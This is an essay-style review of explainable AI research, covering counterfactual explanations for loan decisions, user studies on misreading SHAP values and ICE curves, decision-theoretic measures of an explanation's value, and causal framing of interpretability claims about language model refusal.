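Rarity also seems to be only part of what people care about, so a score based on how common a feature is can't reflect all of it. People asked to change one event in Mr Bianchi's story chose his stop at a bar, but even if he stopped there every evening, it would still be easy to imagine him driving straight home. Baron (2023), in *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, cites experiments in which people focused on typical examples of the other outcome rather than on the smallest change that would produce it, and others in which they were more satisfied with explanations they could act on.

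A useful answer to a why-question also depends on what the listener already knows. Lee and colleagues describe a patient with asthma who is hospitalised after a hard workout. Her doctor, who knows about the asthma, needs to hear about the workout, while her gym partner needs to hear about the asthma. Their general definition of a why-question includes the listener's knowledge, but they mostly assume a listener who knows nothing about the case.

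### Do counterfactual explanations reveal the causes?

Banks could give applicants counterfactual explanations instead of scores. Baron asks whether these provide causal understanding, which he defines as having true beliefs about what caused the model's output. Following Woodward, he counts a feature as a cause if some intervention on it changes the output while the other features stay fixed.

Baron argues that counterfactual explanations always provide some causal information but can't guarantee all of it. If changing a feature reverses the decision, that feature is a cause. If the explanation changes several features at once, we can treat the group as a single variable and call it a cause, but this doesn't guarantee that each feature in it is one. Baron calls a feature part of a cause if it is not a cause alone but is one in combination with others. By this definition, an applicant's suburb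 would be part of a cause in combination with her debt, even if the model ignored suburbs. The third condition of the Halpern-Pearl definition, that no smaller set will do, excludes such irrelevant features.

Most methods miss some causes because they return only the nearest counterfactuals. In Baron's example, Sara earns 60,000, has 20,000 in savings and owes 200,000. She learns that another 4,000 of income or savings would have got her the loan. Clearing her debt might also have worked, which would make the debt a cause too, but the method leaves out such a large change.

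The omission does little harm when an applicant wants advice. It matters more to Alex, another of Baron's applicants, who suspects that the bank refused him because of his race. A dishonest bank could define distance so that a change of race always counts as further away than a change of income or savings. Race would then never appear in an explanation, even if changing it alone would have reversed the decision. An honest bank might exclude race by accident, by using a method that suggests only achievable changes.

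Baron recommends giving people two lists. One contains every cause and every combination of features that together form a cause, perhaps as a searchable database, so that Alex can check whether race appears anywhere. The other contains practical changes that applicants could make to get a loan. The two lists serve the separate aims of contesting a decision and seeking recourse better than any single set of scores could.

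However, the complete list can take a lot of computation. For the refusal with three features, it has two entries: the debt, and the job change together with the move. A model with 20 features has more than a million possible groups, and each feature in a group may have many values to try. Baron acknowledges that nobody has yet shown the computation to be feasible. Alex's question takes much less work if he only wants to know whether race was a but-for cause, because the bank can change the recorded race, keep everything else the same and run the model again.

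## What do people infer from attributions, and do attributions help them?

A bank that sends applicants a list of scores or causes also has to consider what they will conclude from it. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi provide the most detailed evidence on this in *Explanation Navigator*. They trained a neural network on six features of credit applicants and presented it as a system that decides whether to raise a customer's credit card limit. The system rates each applicant from 0 to 100 and approves those who reach 50.

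### Nine interviews

Nine people who had applied for a credit card but had no training in machine learning saw three explanations of an applicant's rating of 31. They saw these in turn: a chart of SHAP values, a counterfactual explanation, and a set of individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, which show how the applicant's rating would change if one feature varied and the others stayed fixed.

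For each explanation, the researchers asked participants which features had the biggest impact, whether a given feature had helped or hurt, whether the rating would rise if that feature increased, and what the applicant could change to reach 50. Participants generally read correctly what an explanation showed directly. When an explanation didn't contain the answer, they rarely said so and usually inferred one from their own assumptions.

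| Explanation | Unsupported conclusion | Participants who drew it |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP values | The sign and size of a score show what would happen if the feature changed | 4 of 9 |
| SHAP values | The signs show which way to change the features to get a better rating | 3 of 9 |
| Counterfactual | The features to change are the ones that mattered most for the original rating | 7 of 9 |
| Counterfactual | The direction of a suggested change shows whether the current value helped or hurt | 4 of 9 |
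| ICE curves | The steepness or shape of a curve shows how important the feature was | 9 of 9 |
| ICE curves | The curve's position at the current value shows what the feature contributed | 6 of 9 |

One participant reasoned that because three features had contributed negatively, their values must be low and "we need to increase them". Bilodeau and colleagues proved this inference invalid for complete and linear methods, and it is risky even without their theorem. For example, one of the six features was the percentage of loans not yet paid off, and a negative score for that could easily mean that the value is too high.

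The researchers themselves accepted as correct one doubtful inference, that we can add the effects shown by separate ICE curves. If a model outputs a × b, both curves for the input (0, 0) are flat, but raising both features to 1 raises the output from 0 to 1.

Next, the participants saw all three explanations side by side. Together these contained every answer, but people tended to pick one explanation and use it for every question. One participant inferred from an ICE curve that the number of loans had helped the applicant, then took the feature's absence from the counterfactual as confirmation. A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation didn't reliably correct the mistakes either. One participant read about SHAP values and still believed that the features in the counterfactual were the important ones.

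### An online test with 316 people

Nine interviews can show what mistakes people make, but not how common those mistakes are. In the online study, Xuan and colleagues randomly assigned 316 people to either SHAP values or ICE curves, and to one of three kinds of support. The first group received only a brief note on what the explanation communicates. The second group could also question a chatbot, which pointed out when the explanation couldn't answer a question and why. The third group used the full version of the chatbot, which also supplied an explanation that could answer the question.

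Participants who had a chatbot were required to ask it at least five questions about each of two sample applicants. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot. They could answer four of these from the explanation, and the correct response to the other six was "cannot tell from this explanation".

| Support | SHAP: answer in the chart | SHAP: answer not in the chart | ICE: answer not in the chart |
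|---|---|---|---|
| Brief note | 67.6% correct | 28.7% correct | 16.4% correct |
| Chatbot that explains the limits | 79.2% | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that also supplies another explanation | 80.4% | 65.7% | 60.6% |

Someone who picked at random from the listed answers would have got about 28% of the unanswerable SHAP questions right, so people with only the note did no better than that. (The overall accuracies that the study gives for SHAP in the first and third groups are 4 to 5 points higher than these separate figures imply.)

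Chatbot users' accuracy rose on the questions the chart could answer. It would have fallen if the chatbots had simply taught them to choose "cannot tell" more often. A more serious concern is that some of the gain may come from extra attention, since the chatbot groups spent about 16 minutes on the study and the others about 10. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two chatbots, whose users spent almost the same time. Supplying another explanation added 16 points for SHAP and 26 for ICE.

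No group in the study used a chatbot that gave another explanation without first explaining the limits of the original. The researchers left out this condition because the approach had failed in the interviews, so the evidence that people need to hear about the limits first comes from nine participants. The researchers also didn't test counterfactual explanations online.

Earlier studies found similar mistakes, including among specialists. Xuan and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which Kaur and colleagues found that data scientists widely misused interpretability tools. In 2022, Collaris and colleagues found that data scientists' expectations of feature scores did not consistently match the assumptions behind the methods. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), an earlier study by Xuan's group, found that people were good at reading what an explanation stated but struggled to identify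 what it left open. Its participants found counterfactual explanations relatively hard to read but were less likely to be misled by them. This is hard to reconcile with the interviews, in which seven of nine people misread the counterfactual, so the online test is worth repeating with counterfactuals.

### Folk concepts of behaviour

Why do people fill the gaps instead of noticing them? Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, argue that people understand an AI system much as they understand a person, by imagining what it believes and wants. Their main example is a self-driving car that hits a wall. Debris on the camera made the car mistake a 20 km/h sign for a 50 km/h sign. It drove too fast, hit a hidden bump and veered off the road. People understand such an event through four elements:

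- **Intent causes** are the things in the world that shaped how the car represented its situation, such as the sign and the debris.
- **Intent** is that representation itself. People will think that the car "believed" the limit was 50 and "wanted" to drive at that speed.
- **External causes** contributed to the crash without affecting what the car "believed". The hidden bump is one.
- **The contrast case** is the alternative against which people explain the event, such as a drive with a clean camera.

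Feature attribution explicitly supplies only the intent causes. Suppose a classifier rates the review "Best Mexican I've ever had!" as positive and "Mexican" gets a high score. As with the shovel in Buijsman's heatmap, the score doesn't show how the classifier interprets the word. A reader who imagines the contrast "Best Indian" may conclude that the classifier responds to countries, while one who imagines "Best fish" may conclude that it responds to types of food. They will then expect different outputs for other reviews, and at least one of them will be wrong.

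The participant who wanted to increase every feature with a negative score supplied the missing intent by assuming that the system wants higher values. This would often be a sensible guess about a human loan officer, because someone who holds a poor payment record against a customer presumably wants to see a better one, but a neural network needn't behave so consistently.

Jacovi and colleagues recommend that explanations include all the elements and let people ask further questions. They argue for this but didn't test it on users. Their account also fits some errors better than others. A counterfactual explanation states its contrast explicitly, but most of the interviewees still drew a wrong conclusion from it. Supplying one missing element evidently doesn't stop people from looking for information the explanation lacks.

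Their standard for success is also hard to use in an applicant's case. They consider an explanation effective if it produces a coherent understanding, one that further examples of the system's behaviour don't contradict. But an applicant usually sees only one decision. If she wrongly believes that a higher income will help her, she won't see anything that contradicts this until she has changed jobs and applied again.

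### Can people predict what the model will do?

Researchers can look for such contradictions by asking people to predict the model's outputs. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two versions of this test. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the original output, and predicts how the model would respond to a changed input. An applicant who wonders whether a raise would change the model's output is attempting counterfactual simulation.

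Most earlier tests used images, and their results were mixed. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Colin and colleagues used heatmaps to teach people about a model, then asked them to predict its outputs. Colin and colleagues found no clear link between how correct a heatmap was by the usual metrics and how well people predicted. But the heatmap methods also differed in visual appearance and complexity, and people can often recognise what is in a picture without help.

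Baer and colleagues avoided both problems. They generated wavy curves and hid either a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) in each one. The rest of the curve contained peaks and valleys of similar size, so only a heatmap showed which one determined the class. The researchers simulated an AI that always followed this rule rather than training a model, so they knew the correct explanation exactly. They then shifted the heatmap so that it overlapped the true region by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Each of the 200 participants saw one level of overlap, practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the class of 20 more without it. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

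| Overlap of the heatmap with the true region | Mean prediction accuracy | Participants who could name the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% overlap than at 100%, but the result for 85% was inconclusive. Perfect heatmaps helped only some people. When shown them, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 16 of the 20 curves correctly, while many others scored close to chance. Nine of those 23 named the wrong pattern when asked what the AI used, and two named none. Good predictions are therefore weak evidence that someone has understood the reason for the output.

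People also couldn't judge their own understanding well. At 55% overlap, where predictions were barely better than guesses, 37% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked. Every group saw a heatmap, so the experiment can't show whether a poor heatmap is worse than no heatmap.

In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) tested both kinds of simulation with 340 participants. Two neural networks classified wines as high or low quality and mushrooms as edible or poisonous. Participants saw the weights of a linear model that imitated the network, a decision tree that imitated it, or both. They had to predict the network's output or reverse it by changing one feature as little as possible.

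The weights helped most with the wines, whose features had a more linear relation to the output, and the trees helped most with the mushrooms. In both cases people were worse at reversing an output than at predicting it, which the researchers attribute to having to reason backwards. This is discouraging for using scores as advice, because the weights had an advantage over SHAP values. In a linear imitation, a positive weight means that raising the feature raises the imitation's output. People given SHAP values would also have to reason backwards, but without that guarantee.

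### Do people make better decisions?

A doctor using a diagnostic model mainly wants to make the right diagnosis, and predicting the model's behaviour matters to her only if it helps her do that. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) summarises several earlier user studies in which explanations didn't significantly improve performance. In one of them, people working with an AI did better than the AI alone, but explaining individual predictions added no significant benefit over showing the model's confidence.

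A staged experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) separates the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. Participants solved logic puzzles and were paid according to how many they got right. They answered first on their own, then after seeing the AI's answer, and then after seeing an explanation of it. They knew that the AI was right about 76% of the time. Their accuracy improved when they saw the AI's answer and then levelled off, while their confidence rose only when they saw the explanation. The explanation always came last, so it could only add to what people had already gained from the answer. Even so, higher confidence without higher accuracy is a problem for anyone who relies on people to catch an AI's mistakes.

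Wrong explanations can make people's decisions worse. Morrison and colleagues gave people deliberately incorrect explanations in a bird-identification task, and their accuracy fell, particularly among non-experts, according to Baer and colleagues. Baer and colleagues also cite studies in which explanations made people rely more on an AI whether or not it was right, and others in which explanations reduced this overreliance.

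*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) provides the clearest evidence of a benefit. It reanalyses two earlier experiments using a decision-theoretic measure of an explanation's value. All three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's decisions when they had to detect deceptive texts, but explanations helped little when they had to judge whether a text was positive or negative. The difference depended largely on how much an explanation could improve on people's unaided decisions.

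People can get this benefit without understanding the model, and even from an explanation that isn't faithful to it. If a highlight draws a reader's attention to a suspicious phrase, she may judge the text better even if she has the wrong idea of why the model flagged it.

### Three causes of failure

When an explanation fails to help someone, the problem could be the score itself, the choice of score, or how they read it. Suppose an applicant sees a score of −10 for her income.

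- **A wrong score.** The bank's software estimated −10, but an exact calculation would have given −2.
- **A right score for another question.** The −10 is correct, and she knows that it compares her with an average applicant. But she wants to know what a raise of 5,000 would do, and the score doesn't tell her.
- **A right score misread.** The −10 is correct, but she concludes from it that a raise is sure to improve her result.

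These need different remedies, and a study that measures only whether people perform better can't distinguish them. Each calls for its own experimental comparison.

| Cause | Comparison that would reveal it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong score | Change how correct the explanation is while keeping its appearance the same | Predictions fell close to guessing when 30% of the heatmap was in the wrong place (Baer and colleagues) |
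| Right score for another question | Keep the case and the interface the same and change the quantity people see | No direct test among these studies |
| Right score misread | Show a correct score and ask questions it can and can't answer, with "cannot tell" as an option | People with a brief note recognised 28.7% of the questions that SHAP values couldn't answer (*Explanation Navigator*) |

The experiment with curves also provides evidence that some people misread heatmaps. Many participants stayed close to chance even with the perfect heatmap, which marked exactly the part of the curve they needed to look at, so wrong or unsuitable scores can't explain their performance. Some had apparently not understood how to use the heatmap. When asked about the AI's rule, six of the 51 participants in that group described only the highlighted areas and didn't mention any feature of the curve.

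The design of *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* could help test whether attributions give people the wrong quantity. Analysts reviewed some cases with no explanation and others with different kinds of Shapley value in an identical layout, so any difference between the kinds should come from what the numbers mean rather than how they look. But comparing the kinds won't reveal whether all of them fail to answer the analyst's question. A fuller test would add a group that sees the result of rerunning the model with the change they care about. If that group predicts well and the groups given correct Shapley values don't, even after learning to read them, then Shapley values are the wrong quantity for the analysts' question.

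### Would training or better interfaces be enough?

A defender of attribution scores can accept that people make all these errors and blame the teaching or the presentation. People also misread medical test results and weather forecasts, and we don't conclude that the numbers are useless. The online study partly supports this defence. People who had used a chatbot recognised far more of the limits, and they did so without the chatbot, though only minutes after using it.

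But even with the most successful chatbot, people were wrong on about a third of the unanswerable questions for SHAP values and two fifths for ICE curves. General expertise doesn't guarantee correct use either, since Kaur and colleagues found widespread misuse among data scientists. In the experiment with curves, many participants still learned nothing they could use after practising with feedback on 20 examples of a very simple rule.

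Better interfaces help most when they change which explanations people see. The only difference between the two chatbots was that the more successful one gave another explanation, often of a different kind, when the original couldn't answer the question. People may also want different explanations at different times. *From Facts to Foils* (Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang, 2025), a study of smart homes with 17 participants, found that people preferred causal explanations when pressed for time and counterfactual ones when they wanted to fix a problem.

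People often seem to want information that an attribution doesn't give them. A language model classified 77.5% of their questions to the chatbots as requests for something the displayed explanation couldn't provide. The share would probably be lower in everyday use, because participants had to ask at least ten questions and some only wanted to know what a term meant. Still, when participants with the full chatbot asked such questions, it supplied another explanation about two thirds of the time.

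The one-feature models A and B have the same score but respond in opposite ways to a small increase in the feature. An untrained reader who takes a positive score to mean "more is better" will be right about A and wrong about B. A trained reader will correctly answer "cannot tell" for both, but that won't help her decide whether to increase the feature.

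## Should a method be designed from a causal quantity or from the user's task?

A reader who correctly answers "cannot tell" still needs an explanation that fits her question, and researchers disagree about how to design one. Some would start with a precisely defined causal quantity, and others with the decision the explanation is meant to improve. A more modest proposal is for researchers to keep the existing methods and report exactly what they computed.

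### Stating the causal quantity

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue for starting with the causal quantity in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They ask researchers to state the estimand, which is the exact quantity that would answer the question, and the class of interventions that would reveal it. They also ask for the equivalence class, which is the set of hypotheses that the available evidence can't tell apart.

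For the applicant who wonders about a raise, the estimand is the change in output when income rises by 5,000 and everything else stays fixed. The intervention changes the number in the income field. If the bank gives her only a complete attribution score, the equivalence class includes both model A and model B from the one-feature example. Writing these down would show the bank that it has sent her the wrong evidence.

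Joshi and colleagues focus mainly on research into the internal activations of language models, the numbers a model computes between its input and its output. Their main example is refusal. Language models refuse many harmful requests, but users find prompts, known as jailbreaks, that make them comply. A researcher can ask about refusal at each of Pearl's three levels.

At the level of association, she collects prompts that the model refused or answered and checks whether the activations h at some layer predict refusal y, meaning that p(y | h) differs from p(y). If they do, refusal can be read from that layer. This doesn't show that the layer produces refusal, because an earlier layer may affect both the activations and the refusal.

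At the level of intervention, a researcher replaces a layer's activations h with chosen values h̃, runs the rest of the model, and compares p(y | do(h = h̃)) with the ordinary refusal rate. A difference shows that changing this layer changes refusal under the conditions she tested. She can't conclude that she has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the same change would work on a new jailbreak.

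At the counterfactual level, a researcher takes one prompt on which a jailbreak succeeded and asks what change to the activations would have made the model refuse. The answer applies to that run and doesn't extend to other prompts without further assumptions.

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This is too pessimistic for a researcher who has the model's weights and a specific change in mind. She can rerun the prompt with the altered activations and the same random draws, and see whether the model refuses. The hard parts are finding a suitable change, deciding which later activations may respond to it, and justifying the claim that she changed "refusal".

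They also classified 186 claims from 50 papers about the internals of models. About half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed, for example because they used "encodes" to describe a result about prediction. They judged a claim's strength largely by its verb, which researchers may use loosely, so the figure measures ambiguous wording rather than false findings.

### Do interventions inside a model avoid the problems with inputs?

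Unlike a model's inputs, its internal components affect one another, so intervening on them lets a researcher follow an effect from one part of the computation to the next. This is a clear advantage over intervening on inputs, but most of the same difficulties remain.

Activation patching, a common technique, copies activations from one run of a model into another. Suppose two components each detect harmful requests, and either is enough to trigger a refusal. Copying the first component's activations from a run on a harmful prompt into a run on a harmless prompt makes the model refuse, but if that component is switched off during a harmful prompt, the model still refuses because the second component detects the harm. The first component is therefore sufficient for refusal but not necessary. Joshi and colleagues cite research suggesting that language models have such alternative pathways.

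The choice of baseline also matters, because replacing an activation with zero, with its average, or with its value on another prompt gives three different interventions. Some of these create combinations of activations that no real prompt would produce. Steering, which adds a fixed direction to the activations, can reliably increase refusals even when it works through a shortcut the model doesn't ordinarily use.

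Internal components are also harder to interpret than the loan applicant's features, because a direction in a network's activations doesn't come with a label such as "income". Researchers often look for meaningful directions with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe each set of activations using a few features from a large collection. They then name the features, sometimes with the help of a language model.

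Many descriptions can fit the same activations equally well. Suppose the activations contain a number s for the sentiment of a text and a number t for its topic. A description that stores s + t and s − t loses no information, because anyone can calculate s and t from it, but neither of its features means "sentiment". Preferring sparse descriptions rules out some alternatives but doesn't guarantee that only one remains. Joshi and colleagues cite a study by Heap and colleagues in which automatic descriptions of features scored well even for networks with random weights.

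Joshi and colleagues propose collecting data in which the concepts vary separately. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no analysis can separate their effects, and the same is true of the effects of income and postcode on repayment. This is the best argument for putting the causal quantity first, because a researcher who starts there can see what evidence is missing before she relies on the result. The main weakness is that the guarantees depend on assumptions about the data that may fail in use. Joshi and colleagues also leave the most important test, whether their framework can predict which findings will fail to generalise, for future work.

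### Defining a correct explanation first

A researcher can also define her estimand perfectly and find that nobody wants to know it. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026), an updated version of their paper on suppressors, therefore proposes that researchers first find out what users need to know. They would then turn those needs into a formal problem, design a method to solve it, analyse the method mathematically and test it on data for which they know the right answer. Improvements such as robustness would come last.

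Haufe and colleagues object that researchers usually invent an algorithm first and then demonstrate it on a few datasets. The paper that introduced LIME, for example, didn't define which features would be correct to highlight, so a feature counted as important if the algorithm highlighted it.

Work on recourse shows what the formal approach can achieve. Karimi and colleagues defined the problem as finding the smallest intervention on a person's circumstances that would change the model's decision, given a causal model of how those circumstances affect one another. This definition let them prove, as comparing heatmaps would not have, that recourse in general requires perfect knowledge of the causal model, which data alone can't provide. They then developed methods that work with partial knowledge.

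Haufe and colleagues have their own formal criterion, the statistical association property, which a method has if every feature it gives nonzero importance is statistically associated with the target. The criterion is easy to test on artificial data, and popular methods fail it by giving suppressors nonzero importance. But they present it as necessary rather than sufficient, and it excludes very little by itself, since even a method that gives every feature a score of 0 has the property.

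The requirement is also wrong for some users. The Pattern method, which Haufe and colleagues recommend for linear models, relates the model to each feature separately. It correctly gives a suppressor a score of 0. But in the postcode example, it would give postcode a positive score even though the bank's model ignores postcode. That score would suit a social scientist studying debt but mislead the rejected applicant.

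Haufe and colleagues describe a developer who wants to know which features a model uses so she can remove the rest. If Pattern gave the patient's age a score of 0 and she removed age, the model could no longer correct the blood pressure readings and its predictions would get worse. So not every purpose that Haufe and colleagues discuss requires the property.

They acknowledge that no formal test can readily confirm that a definition captures what people meant, so they propose that users and specialists from several fields agree on the definition. This reliance on agreement is the weakest point of the proposal, since a team can prove theorems about a badly chosen definition. The proposal is still an improvement on an algorithm without a definition, because a doctor or a regulator can read the definition and object to it.

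### Valuing an explanation by the decision it improves

Guo, Ustun and Hullman do without a definition of a correct explanation. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, they start with a decision. The researcher lists the possible actions and the possible states of the world, states how likely each state is, and assigns a utility u(a, s) to taking action a in state s. An ideal agent who knows all the probabilities and sees some information V can expect a score of

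$$R_V=\mathbb{E}_V\Big[\max_a\;\mathbb{E}\big[u(a,s)\mid V\big]\Big].$$

Let X be the features of a case, A the decisions that people make without the explanation, and ∅ no information at all. Let B₁ and B₀ be the average scores that real people achieve with and without the explanation. The three estimands are

$$\text{theoretic}=R_X-R_\varnothing,\qquad \text{human-complementary}=R_X-R_A,\qquad \text{behavioural}=B_1-B_0 .$$

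Their running example is a doctor who decides whether to perform a biopsy. A biopsy is worth 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and skipping it is worth a fixed amount in between, say 0.5. If 40 of every 100 patients have the disease and the doctor has no other information, the best policy is to skip every biopsy, which scores 0.5 on average.

Now suppose a scan looks suspicious for 40 patients, 32 of whom have the disease, and clear for the other 60, 8 of whom have it. An ideal doctor biopsies only the suspicious cases and scores (32 + 60 × 0.5)/100 = 0.62. Real doctors who see the same scans also biopsy 40 patients, but only 24 of these have the disease, so they score 0.54. An ideal agent who saw only the doctors' decisions could do no better than follow them. With an explanation, the doctors biopsy 40 patients, 28 of whom have the disease, and score 0.58.

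| Estimand | Calculation | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic value | 0.62 − 0.50 = 0.12 | The most that anyone could gain from the scans |
| Human-complementary value | 0.62 − 0.54 = 0.08 | The part of that gain that doctors don't already achieve |
| Behavioural value | 0.58 − 0.54 = 0.04 | The improvement when doctors receive the explanation |

The explanation delivers half of the improvement that was still available. Without the first two figures, a researcher who found a gain of 0.04 couldn't tell whether the explanation was poor or there was little left to gain. She can also calculate both figures before testing the explanation on anyone. If either is close to zero, no explanation is likely to help much with this decision.

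Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation adds nothing for an ideal agent who already has the features and the prediction. They treat the explanation as a calculation from those two things, so it can't contain new information about the outcome being predicted. On this account, explanations help people only because people don't make full use of the information they already have.

The proof doesn't cover someone who is uncertain about the model. Suppose an applicant doesn't know whether the bank's model relies on income or on race, and either model would have rejected him. His features and the rejection are the same in both cases, but a correct explanation would tell him which model he faced. Even an ideal agent would learn something from the explanation, and R_X would no longer be an upper limit.

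### What the decision-theoretic measures found

Guo and colleagues applied the biopsy example to real chest X-rays, with 0.5 as the value of skipping a biopsy. The theoretic value was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the score without information. An ideal agent learned more about the disease from similar past cases than from LIME or SHAP, but all the explanations were far less informative than the features themselves. The "human" decisions came from a program that applied rules to radiologists' reports, so the results don't show what doctors would do.

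In their reanalysis of a study in which people tried to detect deceptive texts, three kinds of explanation helped, including a heatmap that highlighted words at random. The random heatmap raised accuracy by 7 percentage points (confidence interval 3 to 10), compared with 10 points for LIME heatmaps (7 to 13) and 8 for similar examples. The intervals for the two heatmaps overlap. Much of the benefit may therefore have been unrelated to how the model made its predictions.

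A third application was an audit of two text models, one trained on toxic comments and one not. A language model simulating a human judge saw between one and five features from a sparse autoencoder and had to say whether the training data included toxic comments. For an ideal agent, three features were about as good as five. The simulated judge improved by only 4 points with five features, which suggests that it missed information it had been given. Because the judge was simulated, the result still needs to be tested with human auditors.

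The case for starting with the decision is that it measures what the user wants, but the result depends heavily on the utilities. If skipping a biopsy is worth 0.75 instead of 0.5, the score without information rises to 0.75 and the score with the scans rises to 0.77. The theoretic value then drops from 0.12 to 0.02, although the scans and the patients are the same. Guo and colleagues suggest calculating the values for a range of utilities when nobody is sure of the right ones. With images and text, researchers must also sort the cases into coarse groups to estimate R_X, so the "ideal" score is an approximation.

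### The pragmatic position

Some researchers who study the internals of models have also started to organize their work around tasks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, describes how Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind shifted away from trying to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks. The team now chooses problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures progress on proxy tasks, which are smaller tasks that stand in for the real goal. It tries simple methods first, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning, and develops new ones only when these fail.

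Researchers often haven't compared feature attribution with other ways of doing the user's task. An engineer who suspects that an image classifier relies on a watermark could compute heatmaps, but she could also collect the images it misclassifies and look for what they have in common. To justify the heatmaps, a researcher would have to show that engineers find the watermark faster or more reliably with them than by examining the errors, which is a much harder test than beating engineers who received no help.

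Planted faults make such comparisons possible. Sarpong and Commey describe a procedure by Bastings and colleagues in which researchers insert a shortcut into the training texts, such as a word that always accompanies one class. The researchers confirm that the trained model relies on the word, then check whether an attribution method ranks it near the top. Unlike agreement with experts, this test compares the method's ranking with something known about the model. But a method that finds a planted word may still miss a fault spread over a whole sentence.

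*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a mostly favourable review of the pragmatic position, identifies this risk as a case of Goodhart's law, in which a proxy tends to drift further from its goal as people put more effort into improving it. Joshi and colleagues add that success on a proxy carries over to the real goal only if it rules out explanations that would solve the proxy but fail at the goal. They cite evidence from Kantamneni and colleagues that classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features fail when the data change. Testing revealed these failures, as a pragmatist can point out, but someone had to decide which change in the data to test, and a stated estimand helps with that choice.

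A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* raised a different objection, that nobody could have predicted the practical effects of the most important scientific breakthroughs, such as those of Newton and Darwin. This is a reasonable argument for funding some research without an immediate use. It has little bearing on a bank or hospital, which already knows what decisions its explanations are for.

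### Reporting what the scores measure

Sarpong and Commey propose the smallest change. They hold that every attribution method rests on assumptions and that researchers should report them alongside the scores. Their checklist has ten items:

- The first three cover the model and the output being explained, what counts as a feature, and the baseline.
- The next four cover the value function, the path or sampling scheme, the mathematical properties of the method, and the approximation error.
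- The last three cover basic sanity checks, measures of faithfulness and stability, and known ways in which the method can fail in this setting.

The checklist would take little effort and could resolve some apparent conflicts. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Krishna and colleagues that found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between different methods' feature rankings for the same case. Before treating this as a disagreement, Sarpong and Commey would check whether the methods explain the same output and use the same features, value function and baseline.

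But a complete report can still give the user the wrong quantity. One of Sarpong and Commey's two sample reports, on a credit-risk model with 14 features, specifies the value function, the 1,000 reference cases and the correlation of 0.71 between income and debt-to-income ratio. An expert could reproduce the scores from it, but it doesn't include what an applicant may conclude from them or a warning against reading a negative score for income as advice to earn more. Their survey lists this kind of causal reading among the common failures, so the last item of the checklist should have covered it. Explanation cards, by contrast, state which conclusions are safe.

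The checklist also has no item for who will use the explanation or what decision that person faces. Such an item would be easy to add, and it would make authors explain why the quantity they computed is the one the user needs. Sarpong and Commey describe their checklist as a proposal rather than an agreed standard.

### Can the task choose the causal quantity?

These approaches compete less than their supporters suggest, because the user's task can determine which causal quantity a method should estimate. In Guo and colleagues' framework, a decision must involve a state of the world that the person doesn't know. Alex suspects that the bank refused him because of his race, and he must decide whether to contest the refusal or accept it. The unknown state is whether the model would have approved him if his recorded race had been different and nothing else had changed. That is a causal quantity,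 and the most useful explanation for Alex is one that reveals it.

For the doctor, the unknown state is whether the patient has the disease. Facts about the model matter to her only if they help her judge the patient. The two approaches can conflict here. A random heatmap that makes people read more carefully succeeds if we measure only their decisions, even though it doesn't give a true account of the model. We don't have to use one standard for every case, but a hospital that adopts the random heatmap shouldn't also use it to audit the model.

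The same difficulty affects methods that do describe the model correctly. Take the description that stores s + t and s − t instead of sentiment (s) and topic (t). A linear classifier can recover the sentiment by adding the two features and halving the result, so no test of the classifier would reveal the problem this description causes when an engineer edits the text. If she raises the first feature by 2 to make the text more positive and leaves the second alone, she raises s by 1, as she wanted, but she also raises t by 1 and so changes the topic.

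Joshi and colleagues accept that tasks differ in this way. They suggest that classification can work with any linear mixture of the features that keeps the classes separable, while editing a single fact requires features that correspond to individual concepts. Steering falls in between, because finding the group of directions that belongs to a concept may be enough. A researcher who needs only a classifier can therefore stop before isolating individual concepts, provided she reports which mixtures she didn't rule out.

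A bank can't develop a separate method for every question its customers might ask, so it has a practical reason to want a more general one. Stating the estimand shows which questions can share an answer. The result of raising the recorded income by 5,000 is useful both to an applicant who expects a raise in her present job and to an auditor checking whether that increase counts against her. It isn't useful to an applicant who would have to change jobs to earn the extra money.
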